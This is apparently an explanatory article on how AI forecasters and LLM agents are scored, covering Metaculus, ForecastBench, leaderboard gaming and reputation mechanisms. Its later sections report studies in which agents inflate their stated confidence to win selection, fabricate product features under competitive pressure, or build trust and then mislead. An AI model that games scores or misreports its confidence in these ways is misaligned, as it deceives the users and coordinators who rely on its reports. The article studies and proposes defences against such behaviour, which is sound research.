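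Some contests offer only recognition. In Stanford AIMS's *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which ran from September to November 2026, entrants submitted code that predicted whether an AI system had answered a test question correctly. The organisers used the Brier score to evaluate the predictions on answers they had never released. The top teams get to speak at a workshop and are named as co-authors on a paper, and the top ten must publish their code to appear in the final ranking.

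### The professionals' shrinking lead

Metaculus also compares the ten best bots with ten of its Pro Forecasters on a sample of the questions (99 in spring 2026). It combines each group's forecasts into one, usually by taking the median. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

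| Season | Bot team's average score | Equivalent bot forecast where the professionals gave the outcome 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 60% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest figure with a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. This doesn't prove they are equal, because the margin of error, calculated from the p-value, is about 6 points either way, so either team could be a few points better. But the result rules out a current lead of 20 points, which the professionals had in mid-2025.

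The professionals had three days for each question in the spring contest and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had 90 minutes, and Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts to prevent copying. In a combined ranking for summer 2026, individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring.

Choosing bots by their records made a large difference. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer 2026, which is like giving 53% to an outcome that the professionals gave 60%. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their scores on questions that the professionals don't answer, then tests them on questions that the professionals do. As with the superforecasters, luck alone would not have carried over to the second set of questions, so the 12-point difference is good evidence that a record of a couple of hundred questions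 identifies better forecasters.

Some of the gain comes from the work of the bots' makers. Metaculus runs dozens of simple bots that share one short prompt and differ mostly in the underlying model. The best of these came 2nd of 96 in mid-2025 (top 2%), 14th of 134 that autumn (top 10%) and 18th of 173 in spring 2026 (still top 10%). According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winners average several forecasts, recalibrate the result and keep it between a minimum and a maximum.

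Capping can raise a model's logarithmic score, because that score punishes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a model's forecasts of 99.9% come true only 99% of the time. Lowering them all to 99% gains an average of 1.4 points on each such question, which is more than the professionals' lead in spring. In this case, the incentive to climb the leaderboard leads the model's maker to correct its overconfidence, which produces better probabilities.

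Bots have done even better in the Cup. On 20 August 2026, a bot called laertes led the summer season with 661 points to the best human's 621, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports these standings and says that an agent from Preseen, a company he works with, came third in the spring Cup. He compares such results to exhibition matches. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions.

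The Cup is a weaker test than the contest with the professionals, because Metaculus shows everyone the community forecast once a question's hidden period ends. Metaculus says this forecast averages a Peer score of 14.8 and has ranked in the top ten of its leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016. A bot that started from the community forecast and adjusted it sensibly would do very well, and nobody seems to have measured how many bots do this.

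A high rank in a large field can also be misleading. One of Metaculus' simple bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. *AI Forecasting in 2026* also compares it with the 54 entrants who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, and it came 33rd there too. Most of the people it beat had answered fewer questions, which a bot's maker can avoid with almost no effort.

### ForecastBench and the price in the prompt

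Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative's site. Software generates the other half from data series such as share prices. In 2024, the best models forecast only about as well as a survey of the general public. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an October 2025 update by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that superforecasters had a modest lead over the best model, GPT-4.5.

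In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41 against the hypothesis of equal accuracy. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16, so they may have matched the superforecasters or been less accurate. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which the institute considers the better test of judgement because they often concern one-off events.

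The human forecasts in this comparison date from July 2024, and the institute adjusts statistically for question difficulty to compare the two periods. It acknowledges that this adjustment grows less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a stake in the answer, but its own research on teams supports the objection.

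Another criticism of ForecastBench is that entrants can copy market prices. For each market question, the benchmark gives them the market's price from ten days before forecasts are due. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous post with published code, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a system would get by submitting the price unchanged. The benchmark's index has a maximum of 100, and always answering 50% scores 50.

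| Entrant on market questions | Index (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same kind of test models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Submitting the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the test models had almost no useful information about these questions, and when they adjusted the price, they made it less accurate on average. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day their forecasts were due. That is a strict standard, because this price was ten days newer than the one the forecasters had seen. But three quarters of the entries on the published leaderboard also scored no better than the older price.

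Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to demonstrably beating the market, with average squared errors 0.022 and 0.017 lower than the market's. Both would fail a statistical test that allowed for 527 attempts, though Dominus argues that a less strict test is appropriate because other people had singled them out beforehand.

Some highly ranked systems do seem to follow the market price. One anonymous entry in the top 30 was within half a percentage point of that price on 67% of questions, and another on 58%. Dominus points out that this doesn't prove copying, since a good independent forecast should often agree with a good market. The superforecasters had the prices too, and one wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right.

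A cleaner way to detect independent information is to average a system's forecasts with the market's and see whether the result is more accurate than the market alone. A system that copied the market price would add nothing. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that was slightly less accurate than the market on 1,610 questions, but combining its forecasts with the market's was more accurate than the market alone, so they must have contained information that the price did not. A leaderboard that ranks systems only by their own accuracy would put this system below a program that repeats the price.

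### Betting on one outcome

A system can also reach the top by gambling, which is much more attractive when many questions depend on the same event. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn about this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 100 questions depend on which side wins an evenly balanced election. A bot that forecasts 50% scores 0.25 on each of them. A bot that puts 100% on the same side in all 20 improves its benchmark average by 0.05 if that side wins and worsens it by 0.15 if it loses.

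The gambler therefore has an even chance of a lead more than twice as large as Cassi's lead over the market. If the 20 questions had been unrelated coin tosses, it would have needed to get at least 16 right to gain anything, which happens about 0.6% of the time. A developer with two entries could back one side with each and be sure that one of them would do well. Benchmarks accept several systems from one developer. Three entries from the company Torchcast topped ForecastBench's preliminary table in July 2026, though there is no sign that it used them this way.

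Metaculus reduces the weight of bot questions whose outcomes may be related. When it recalculated the spring ranking without the weights, the same ten bots ranked highest and only the eighth and tenth changed places. Related questions therefore probably didn't decide who won that season.

Some makers of AI forecasters found another way to score higher without predicting better. Some questions ask for a number, such as how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month, and a forecaster spreads probability over the possible range. If the site treats the range as continuous, a smooth forecast gives some probability to impossible answers such as 61.5 aircraft. These makers put all the probability on whole numbers, which Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution" because of its spikes. If only a quarter of the range contained possible answers, this would quadruple the probability on the right one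 and gain 139 points. People can't easily do the same because they have to draw their forecasts on a screen. Metaculus now converts such questions, when it notices them, to a format that allows only the possible answers.

### Choosing which version to publish

Developers of general chatbots compete on LM Arena, a leaderboard where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings. Unlike forecasting scores, these ratings depend on users' opinions, with no later outcome to check them against.

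Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had tested many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and then published the rating of the best. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, and luck typically moved a version's rating by 10 points either way, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. Collecting fresh votes after release removes that error, but the model will still be one that was chosen to please voters.

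Meta entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which reached second place. It released a different version to the public, so anyone who chose Llama 4 because of that ranking did not get the model that earned it. *TechCrunch* reported in April 2025 that the public version ranked 32nd when the site added it.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studies how a leaderboard affects what developers build. In its model, each developer divides its investment among skills such as coding and mathematics to maximise the number of comparisons it wins minus the cost of the investment. Developers with similar technology end up with similar LLMs, while those with different strengths may specialise. If each further improvement costs more than the last, developers who are behind can catch up.

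Raman and colleagues used LM Arena ratings of 422 models from March 2024 to September 2026. In categories where a developer was 10 points further behind the best rival, its next model improved by 4.8 points more. The relationship held for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to test. Developers still kept some distinct strengths. Google and Meta did relatively better at creative writing and worse at coding. Raman and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that the leaderboard caused the catching up, and developers would want to fix their weak subjects even without one.

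They also found that the gap between the first and tenth models shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026, and the gap between the first and fiftieth by 66%. A model that gains 20 points by luck now passes more rivals than it used to, so selective publication improves its rank more. Raman and colleagues cite other research on how to manipulate these leaderboards, including by rigging votes.

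### Training a model on its score

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, software scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward is a proper score, this should push the model's stated probabilities towards how often events happen.

In an early experiment, *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) had two fairly small models write several forecasts for each question, then trained them to prefer whichever forecast was closer to the outcome. The questions had all resolved after the models' training data ended. Accuracy improved by 7% to 10% over both the original models and copies trained on randomised preferences. But the reward is not quite proper, because picking the closer of two forecasts is a winner-take-all contest, which may teach a model to exaggerate.

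In a second paper that year, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel and colleagues avoided the problem by basing each forecast's reward on its own Brier score. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 110,000 questions, most of them written by software. On new questions, the average of seven of its forecasts had a Brier score of 0.193, not significantly different from that of OpenAI's much larger o1. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The trained model's calibration error was 0.042, significantly better than o1's.

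Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, worked with factual questions instead of forecasts. Their model had to give an answer and then state how confident it was. The reward was one point for a right answer, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model states $q$, the expected reward is

$$p - \left[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

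If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the model does best to state a confidence of $p$. Its average reward is then $p^2$, so it also gains by finding answers that are more likely to be right. With only the Brier penalty and no point for a right answer, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0%.

The usual reward gives a point for a right answer and ignores confidence. On questions that require combining several facts, the model trained with it was right about 63% of the time but stated almost complete confidence in nearly every answer, for a calibration error of about 0.37. The model trained with the new reward was right about 62% of the time, with a calibration error of about 0.03. The new reward also improved calibration on kinds of question that were not in the training set.

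*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar mixture of correctness and Brier score to open-ended questions about the news. Training improved the accuracy and calibration of an 8-billion-parameter model until it matched much larger commercial models. The better calibration carried over to standard tests unrelated to forecasting.

These results suggest that a proper score works well as a training signal, without the doubt about whether an unpaid person cares about their score. But a training set has the same weaknesses as a leaderboard. If the prompts include market prices, a model can probably raise its score most easily by learning to repeat them. Trainers also mostly use past events, to avoid waiting years for outcomes. Paleka and colleagues warn that such questions can leak their answers, for example when somebody writes the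 question after reading the news report. A model trained on enough of these would learn to spot clues in the wording that are missing from questions about the future.

### When a wrong answer costs nothing

Most tests of general knowledge and reasoning give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of guessing correctly averages 0.2 points by guessing and none by declining, so always guessing gives it a higher score. Developers who tune their models for such tests, or train on the same kind of reward, will get models that guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and OpenAI's summary of the paper illustrates it with two of the company's models on a test of factual questions.

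| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

A table that counts only right answers puts o4-mini ahead. Subtracting the wrong ones reverses the order by a wide margin.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a measure of guessing based on AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. Of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, the measure is the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. The rates for leading models from the same few months differ more than tenfold. In November 2026, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* gave 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. A month earlier, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4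 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Suppose two models each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 50, one guesses wrong 59% of the time and the other 4%, and both otherwise decline to answer. The first gives about 30 wrong answers and the second gives two. They tie if only right answers count, but if each wrong answer loses a point, they score about 20 and 48. The guessing rate would still be a poor target by itself, because a model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of zero.

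The penalty for a wrong answer determines how sure a model should be before it answers. If a wrong answer loses one point, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the question and setting the penalty to match. For a model to answer only when it is more than 75% sure, a wrong answer must lose three points, and for 90% it must lose nine. A test for medical advice could use the 90% threshold, and a trivia quiz could use 75%.

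## AI agents chosen by their stated confidence and track record

Some AI systems put the same question to several agents, which are programs built on large language models that can search, run code and send messages. Each agent gives an answer and states how likely that answer is to be right. A coordinator, usually another program, uses only the one or two answers with the highest stated confidence, because checking or acting on all of them would take too many resources. An agent's stated confidence is therefore a forecast that also affects whether its answer is used.

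An agent's selection benefit is what it gains when the coordinator uses its answer, which could be exposure, influence over the result or future tasks. As with the public leaderboards, this benefit can change an agent's reports only through training, instructions or the owner's choice between versions. Most experiments have used instructions, telling the agent what selection is worth.

### Confidence when nothing depends on it

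Models overstate their confidence even when they haven't been told they gain by it. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, studied a system in which three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b discussed olympiad mathematics problems and the most confident copy spoke next. Across 4,181 problems, the copies claimed 79% confidence on average and were right 52% of the time. Their Brier score was 0.302, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 52% every time.

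The most confident copy was right in 49.7% of rounds, compared with 49.0% for a randomly chosen copy, so the coordinator gained almost nothing by asking the copies how confident they were. With another open model, gemma-4-31B-it, the most confident agent was right less often than a random one, by 5.6 percentage points in one subject and 11.2 in another.

A coordinator can easily correct consistent overconfidence. Jiang and colleagues used some problems to measure how often answers at each level of stated confidence were correct. On the other problems, they replaced the stated confidence with that frequency, and the Brier score fell to 0.208. But the correction never reverses the order of two agents, so it doesn't help the coordinator choose between them. It also works only while agents exaggerate in the same way as before, and an agent that gains from being selected may change how much it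 exaggerates.

The stated confidence may not belong to the answer the system uses. In this system, each copy stated an answer and a confidence in a private poll, and the winner then wrote a public message. In 20.4% of cases, the public answer differed from the one that had won the turn, so scoring the stated confidence would grade an answer that was not used.

### What agents report when selection pays

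*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how a reward for being selected changes the confidence that agents report. Six agents answered each of 200 web-search queries, and a coordinator used two of the six. The agents ran on three models of different strength. The researchers held each agent's answer, evidence and initial stated confidence fixed, then asked the same model for a final confidence.

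They did this under three sets of instructions. In the neutral version, they only asked again. In another, they told the agent that it would benefit from being selected, and in the last, they added a reward based on the Brier score of the stated confidence. Each version produced 1,200 reports.

| Instructions | Average confidence compared with neutral | Agents that rose above the cut-off, of those first below it |
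|---|---|---|
| Neutral | No change | 0% |
| Selection pays | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| Selection pays, with a Brier reward | +0.070 | 51.6% |

Confidence is measured from 0 to 1 here, so the benefit raised the average reported confidence by about 22 percentage points. The Brier reward removed two thirds of that increase, but more than half of the agents that should have been below the cut-off were still above it.

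The neutral version is an important control because a model gives different numbers when asked twice. The neutral reports differed from the first ones by an average of 0.185 in either direction. The shift of 0.070 under the Brier reward is smaller than this noise, but it is consistently upward (95% confidence interval 0.053 to 0.088).

These figures describe what the models wrote under different instructions, and they do not show that a model wants to be selected the way a person wants a promotion. A model whose prompt mentions a payoff may treat earning it as the task. The coordinator gets the same inflated number either way, but the reason for the inflation affects whether the model would also inflate its confidence in a system whose prompt never mentioned a payoff.

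An inflated claim is also weak evidence that an agent had a motive to inflate it. In *EAIR* (2026), AI delegates bid to review a software contract worth $180,000 a year by stating how capable they were, and an orchestrator chose one. When each delegate first ran alone, the one whose role gave it an incentive to overclaim was almost perfectly calibrated. The worst overclaimer had no such incentive, and its bid exceeded its measured capability by 0.148 on average. A round of competitive bidding made the bids more assertive in 12 of 30 runs, but the results were too uncertain to show whether it changed how often the orchestrator chose the wrong delegate.

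### Why a small exaggeration pays

Zhou and colleagues prove that adding a Brier reward cannot remove the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose an agent believes its answer has a probability $q$ of being right and reports $q+d$. This worsens its expected Brier score by $d^2$, as it would for a human forecaster. If the system gives the Brier score a weight of $\eta$, the exaggeration costs $\eta d^2$. If it also lifts the agent over the cut-off, the agent gains the selection benefit $b$. The exaggeration therefore pays whenever

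$$b > \eta d^2.$$

With a weight of 1 and a benefit of 0.04, an agent comes out ahead if it exaggerates by less than 20 percentage points and is selected as a result. An agent that believes 60% and needs 70% for selection loses 0.01 by claiming 70% and gains 0.04. If it needed 85%, it would lose 0.0625 by claiming that, so it would do better to report 60%.

Putting more weight on the score only slowly shrinks the distance from the cut-off within which an agent gains by lying. Quadrupling the weight halves this distance, from 0.2 to 0.1, and a weight of 100 still leaves 0.02. Some distance always remains because the agent gets the full benefit of selection as soon as it crosses the cut-off, while the penalty for a tiny lie is close to zero.

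The agent also has to know roughly where the cut-off is. Suppose it thinks the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each extra point of confidence raises its chance of selection by one point, and its expected gain from exaggerating by $d$ is $bd - \eta d^2$. This is highest at $d = b/2\eta$, or 0.02 with the numbers above. If every agent adds the same two points, the coordinator still picks the right ones. Hiding rivals' reports should therefore reduce the damage, much as hiding the leaderboard should in a contest between people.

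Zhou and colleagues also ran a test that gave agents more information. Each model saw its rivals' reports and could use a tool that listed its expected payoff from every possible report but did not mark the best one. Under the Brier reward, 75.3% of the agents crossed the cut-off, up from 51.6% without the tool. The two tests used different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but the increase resembles what Danz and colleagues found with students, who misreported more often when the screen showed their chances of winning.

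### Cancelling the benefit of selection

To fix this, Zhou and colleagues propose the Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism (APSM), which changes what the system pays each agent.

1. Subtract the selection benefit from the payment to any agent that the coordinator selects, so that selection brings no profit in itself.
2. Charge each selected agent for the rivals it displaced. The charge is the value that the others would have had without this agent, judged by their own reports, minus the value they have with it.
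3. Check a random sample of answers, including those that the coordinator did not use. Pay a selected agent if its answer proves right, and pay every checked agent a reward based on its Brier score.
4. Divide the payments in step 3 by the chance of a check, so that their average is the same as if the system had checked every answer.

Suppose there is one place, worth 1, and the best rival reports 70%. An agent that believes 60% and reports 60% is not selected and pays no charge. If it reports 75%, it takes the place and owes 0.70, the value of the rival's report. It expects to earn only 0.60, because its answer is right 60% of the time, and it expects to lose another 0.0225 on its Brier score. Lying therefore leaves it 0.1225 worse off on average. An agent that believes 80% would also owe 0.70 but would expect to earn 0.80. With a single place, the charge works like a second-price auction,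 in which the winner pays the runner-up's bid.

Zhou and colleagues prove that an honest report is then the agent's only best response, whatever the others report. They tested the mechanism and a 2011 method on models equipped with the payoff tool. The 2011 method cancels the benefit and adds a proper score but does not charge an agent for displacing rivals.

| Payment rule | Average gap between report and original belief | Agents that crossed the cut-off | Queries with the same selection as honest reports |
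|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward only | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Older method, with the benefit cancelled | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| APSM | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Nearly all the improvement came from cancelling the benefit, and the simpler method matched the honest selection more often. The charge for displaced rivals helps when agents estimate their payoffs badly. In simulations that added noise to these estimates, a program chose the report with the highest estimated payoff. Its reports changed the selection 11.2% of the time under APSM, compared with 18.6% under the older method.

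Better reports also led to better results in a task where six specialist agents diagnosed each database fault and the coordinator forwarded two of the diagnoses. The success rate rose from 62.7% under the Brier reward to 90.7% under APSM. In this test too, a program chose each report to maximise the payoff, so the figures apply to agents that calculate their best report perfectly, and a language model may do worse.

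The proof needs strong assumptions. The operator must know the selection benefit exactly and measure it in the same units as the payments. Agents must care only about their average payoff in the current round, and must not collude or change their answers to suit the rule. Random checks make it harder to assume that agents care only about averages. When the operator checked 10% of answers, the variance of the payments was 15 to 30 times its level with full checking, and in more than half of the rounds the operator checked nobody. An owner who dislikes risk might then prefer a safer, dishonest report.

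If the operator overlooks part of a benefit, agents near the cut-off again have an incentive to lie. For example, if the operator underestimates a benefit of 0.04 by 5%, 0.002 is left unaccounted for. Under the older method, an agent would then profit by overtaking any rival less than 4.5 percentage points ahead. Under APSM, with a place worth 1, that margin shrinks to 0.2 points. In tests with a 5% error, APSM chose the same agents as it would under honest reporting only 46.5% of the time, and the older method did so about 15% of the time. This is a serious problem when the benefit is reputation, because the value of a better record depends on tasks that nobody has assigned yet.

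Language models also don't always behave as a proof predicts. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had agents submit preferences to rules that match two sides of a market, such as pupils and schools. The agents reported truthfully much more often than people had in comparable experiments. But a rule that makes honesty a best strategy for everyone did not always produce more honesty than a rule without that guarantee. An operator therefore has to test a payment rule on the models that will use it.

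### Keeping a record over many rounds

A coordinator can rely less on what agents claim if it remembers how their earlier answers turned out. Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a system that assigns tasks to GPT-4 agents partly by reputation, a number between 0 and 1. After each task, the agent gets a score $S$ for quality and speed, and the system updates its reputation $\rho$ with a moving average:

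$$\rho_{\text{new}} = \lambda\rho_{\text{old}} + (1-\lambda)S.$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much an agent's past reputation counts toward its new one. With a weight of 0.9, an agent with a reputation of 0.95 that fails a task completely drops to 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Each perfect round then closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1. The agent needs eleven perfect rounds to recover, reaching 0.949 after the tenth and 0.954 after the eleventh.

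Qi and colleagues argue that their agents have no rational reason to overstate their abilities, because the payoff formula penalises an agent for lacking the skills a task requires. But the formula takes those skills from a profile that the agent fills in when it registers. An agent that claims every skill avoids the penalty and is more likely to get the task. The system lowers the claimed skills only after the agent has done badly on tasks that use them.

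Another way to keep a record is to count successes and failures. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a Bayesian version of this in a system called RAPS, described in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*. Each agent keeps its own counts for every other agent, starting from one success and one failure. The estimated reliability is the share of successes in these counts, so an agent with three successes in three tasks gets 4/5, or 80%, and one with 300 in 300 gets 99.7%. Unlike a moving average, the counts also show how much evidence the estimate is based on.

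However, plain counting lowers an agent's reliability too slowly when an agent with a long record starts to fail. After 198 successes its reliability is 99.5%, and ten failures in a row lower it only to 94.8%. Li and colleagues therefore shrink the old counts before adding each new result. If they shrink them by 10% each time, the total settles at ten, and a failure lowers an agent's count of successes from 9.5 to 8.55. Its reliability falls from 0.95 to 0.855, as it does under the moving average.

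### When cheating once still pays

Under the moving average, a single failure lowers an agent's income in later rounds. Suppose an agent usually scores 0.95, has a reputation of 0.95 and earns its owner $10 times its reputation each round. After one complete failure, it earns $0.95 less in the next round, about $0.86 less in the one after, and so on, with the loss shrinking by a tenth each time. The losses add up to $9.50, which is one round's normal income.

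Changing the weight on the past doesn't change this total. With a weight of 0.5, the first loss is $4.75 and the losses then halve every round, which again adds up to $9.50. A lower weight makes the losses come sooner, but the owner still profits from any single deception worth more than $9.50, even if everybody notices it.

In practice an agent can expect to lose less by deceiving. If the coordinator notices only half of all deceptions, one that earns the agent $4.75 breaks even. If the owner plans to shut the agent down after five more rounds, the agent avoids the later losses, so a deception that everyone notices costs it $3.89, and one in the last round costs it nothing.

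A cut-off increases the penalty but can shut agents out permanently. If the coordinator uses only agents with a reputation of at least 0.90, an agent that has dropped to 0.855 earns nothing until it has had four perfect rounds, which it cannot have if nobody gives it a task. An operator who wants honest but unlucky agents to recover has to test some of the agents it doesn't use, which is another reason for the random checks in APSM.

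### Whether a falling reputation changes behaviour

The arithmetic assumes that an agent considers its future income. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on whether language models do. The study used a simulated marketplace, built from real brand catalogues, in which agents wrote product listings and competed for buyers. Each agent saw only some of a product's true features, and any feature it added that the product did not have counted as a fabrication.

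The researchers told four models to be honest but also put them under competitive pressure, and between 63% and 80% of the features the models added were fabrications. Rewording the instruction did not reliably help. The most effective wording, which described the penalty for lying, worked only on the two closed models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their fabrication rates were still 48% and 43%.

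The platform in this marketplace cannot check the listings and sees only complaints. Some misled buyers complain, and a few satisfied ones complain by mistake. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that ignores complaints up to the level an honest seller would receive. Above that level, it takes more reputation from highly rated sellers, because buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less and so report fewer of their lies. For the same excess of complaints, the penalty is 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect rating as for one with a rating of zero.

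The margin for mistaken complaints protected honest sellers, who kept all their sales, compared with 96% under a moving-average rule and under Bayesian counting, and 91% under a flat penalty. But a seller can use the margin to hide small lies. When the researchers told models to do this, the models badly misjudged the margin. They made up 47% to 77% of the features they added and lost their ratings as a result.

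The penalty alone barely changed how much the agents lied. Lying fell when the researchers also added a note to the agent's prompt each time its rating dropped. The note did not mention honesty, but reminded the agent to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider whatever might have reduced them. Adding it cut fabrication by about 60 percentage points in the two open models, Gemma and Llama, and by 17 and 34 points in the closed ones. An irrelevant note of the same length, added at the same moments, had no effect.

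Those reductions occurred when the agent kept the note for the rest of the run. Without this memory, agents stopped lying while their ratings were falling and started again once the ratings had recovered. A person who has lost customers by lying will usually remember it, but a language model has only what its training and prompt contain. An agent's concern for its future may therefore depend on what its owner chooses to store.

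Yang and colleagues interpret the result as self-interested honesty, since agents lied freely when lying carried no penalty. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. Every agent that received the note was also penalized, so the design cannot separate the effect of the penalty from that of a prompt to reconsider. Yang and colleagues also report that when a note appeared in every round, agents became honest even where lying carried no penalty, which suggests that a reminder can be enough.

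The agents' own explanations are inconclusive. Under the penalty and the note, 62% to 80% of their stated reasons mentioned correcting themselves. But when, in every round, the prompt explained the link between lying and lost sales, 27% to 69% did, and about half of the added features were still false. Yang and colleagues treat these statements as self-reports, not as a record of how the model reached its decision.

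### Agents that earn trust and then abuse it

An attacker may want a good reputation only for the influence it brings. Suppose ten agents vote on the answer to a mathematics problem, with each vote weighted by reputation. Three malicious agents with a reputation of 0.95 each have a combined weight of 2.85. Seven honest agents with a reputation of 0.40 each have a combined weight of 2.80, so the malicious agents win with any wrong answer they agree on.

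Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, try to prevent this by examining each answer before giving the agent's record full weight. Their system scores an answer by its agreement with the other answers and by the judgement of a small language model that checks it against the question. Another model checks for signs of manipulation. If an answer looks suspicious, even an agent with an excellent record loses influence on the current question, and the suspicion also counts against it on later ones. The system also limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same underlying model.

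The researchers ran ten agents, three of them malicious, on 100 tasks from each of three datasets, and let seven agents into each vote. They compared MiniRep with seven alternatives, including Bayesian counting, under 112 conditions per dataset, which combined seven kinds of attack, four mixtures of strong and weak models, and four choices of which agents were malicious.

| Task and measure | Best alternative, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best alternative, under attack | MiniRep, under attack |
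|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, accuracy | 59.25% | 66.75% | 54.37% | 61.95% |
| Labelling emotions, exact match | 21.50% | 21.75% | 19.59% | 21.16% |
| Labelling emotions, partial credit | 36.42% | 34.42% | 34.87% | 33.94% |
| Programming, tasks solved | 79.50% | 77.75% | 77.92% | 78.15% |

MiniRep made a large gain in mathematics, where it beat every alternative in 84 of the 112 conditions. The other results are mixed. Some attackers behaved well until they had a good reputation and then attacked. In the eight programming conditions with these attackers, MiniRep beat the best alternative in five and tied in two. But the five wins were by one to three tasks out of 100, which could easily be luck.

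MiniRep has no access to the correct answers, and an agent's record depends partly on how often it agreed with the others. An agent that is right when the rest are wrong will therefore tend to lose reputation. WOMAC, which scores people against their best rivals, has the same weakness.

In RAPS, each agent uses a language model to judge every message it receives and keeps its own counts of the results. An agent can also ask others for their opinions of a sender, but it rejects any opinion that differs too much from its own unless it already trusts the agent that gave it. This makes it harder for attackers to spread false praise, but it also means that agents will ignore a little-known agent that is the first to notice a traitor. Li and colleagues tested RAPS on general-knowledge questions, with some agents instructed to mislead.

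| Truthful agents | Misleading agents | Accuracy without reputation | Accuracy with reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 86.9% | 88.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 83.7% | 87.6% |
| 3 | 2 | 69.3% | 84.3% |
| 2 | 3 | 33.3% | 83.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 53.6% | 86.3% |

Reputation removed almost all the damage, even when most of the agents were misleading. But a single agent reasoning step by step also scored 83.0% on these questions, so with three attackers among five agents, the reputation system only matched one honest agent working alone. The attack was also easier to detect than one by agents that first build a long good record, because these agents were instructed to mislead.

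### Copies that fail together

Copies of one model often make the same mistake for the same reason, which rarely happens among people with good records. In Jiang and colleagues' mathematics rounds, a copy chosen at random was right 49.0% of the time, and at least one of the three copies was right 54.9% of the time. If three agents were each right 49% of the time and their errors were unrelated, at least one of them would be right 87% of the time. Usually either all the copies were right or none was, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them would have been right only 54.9% of the time.

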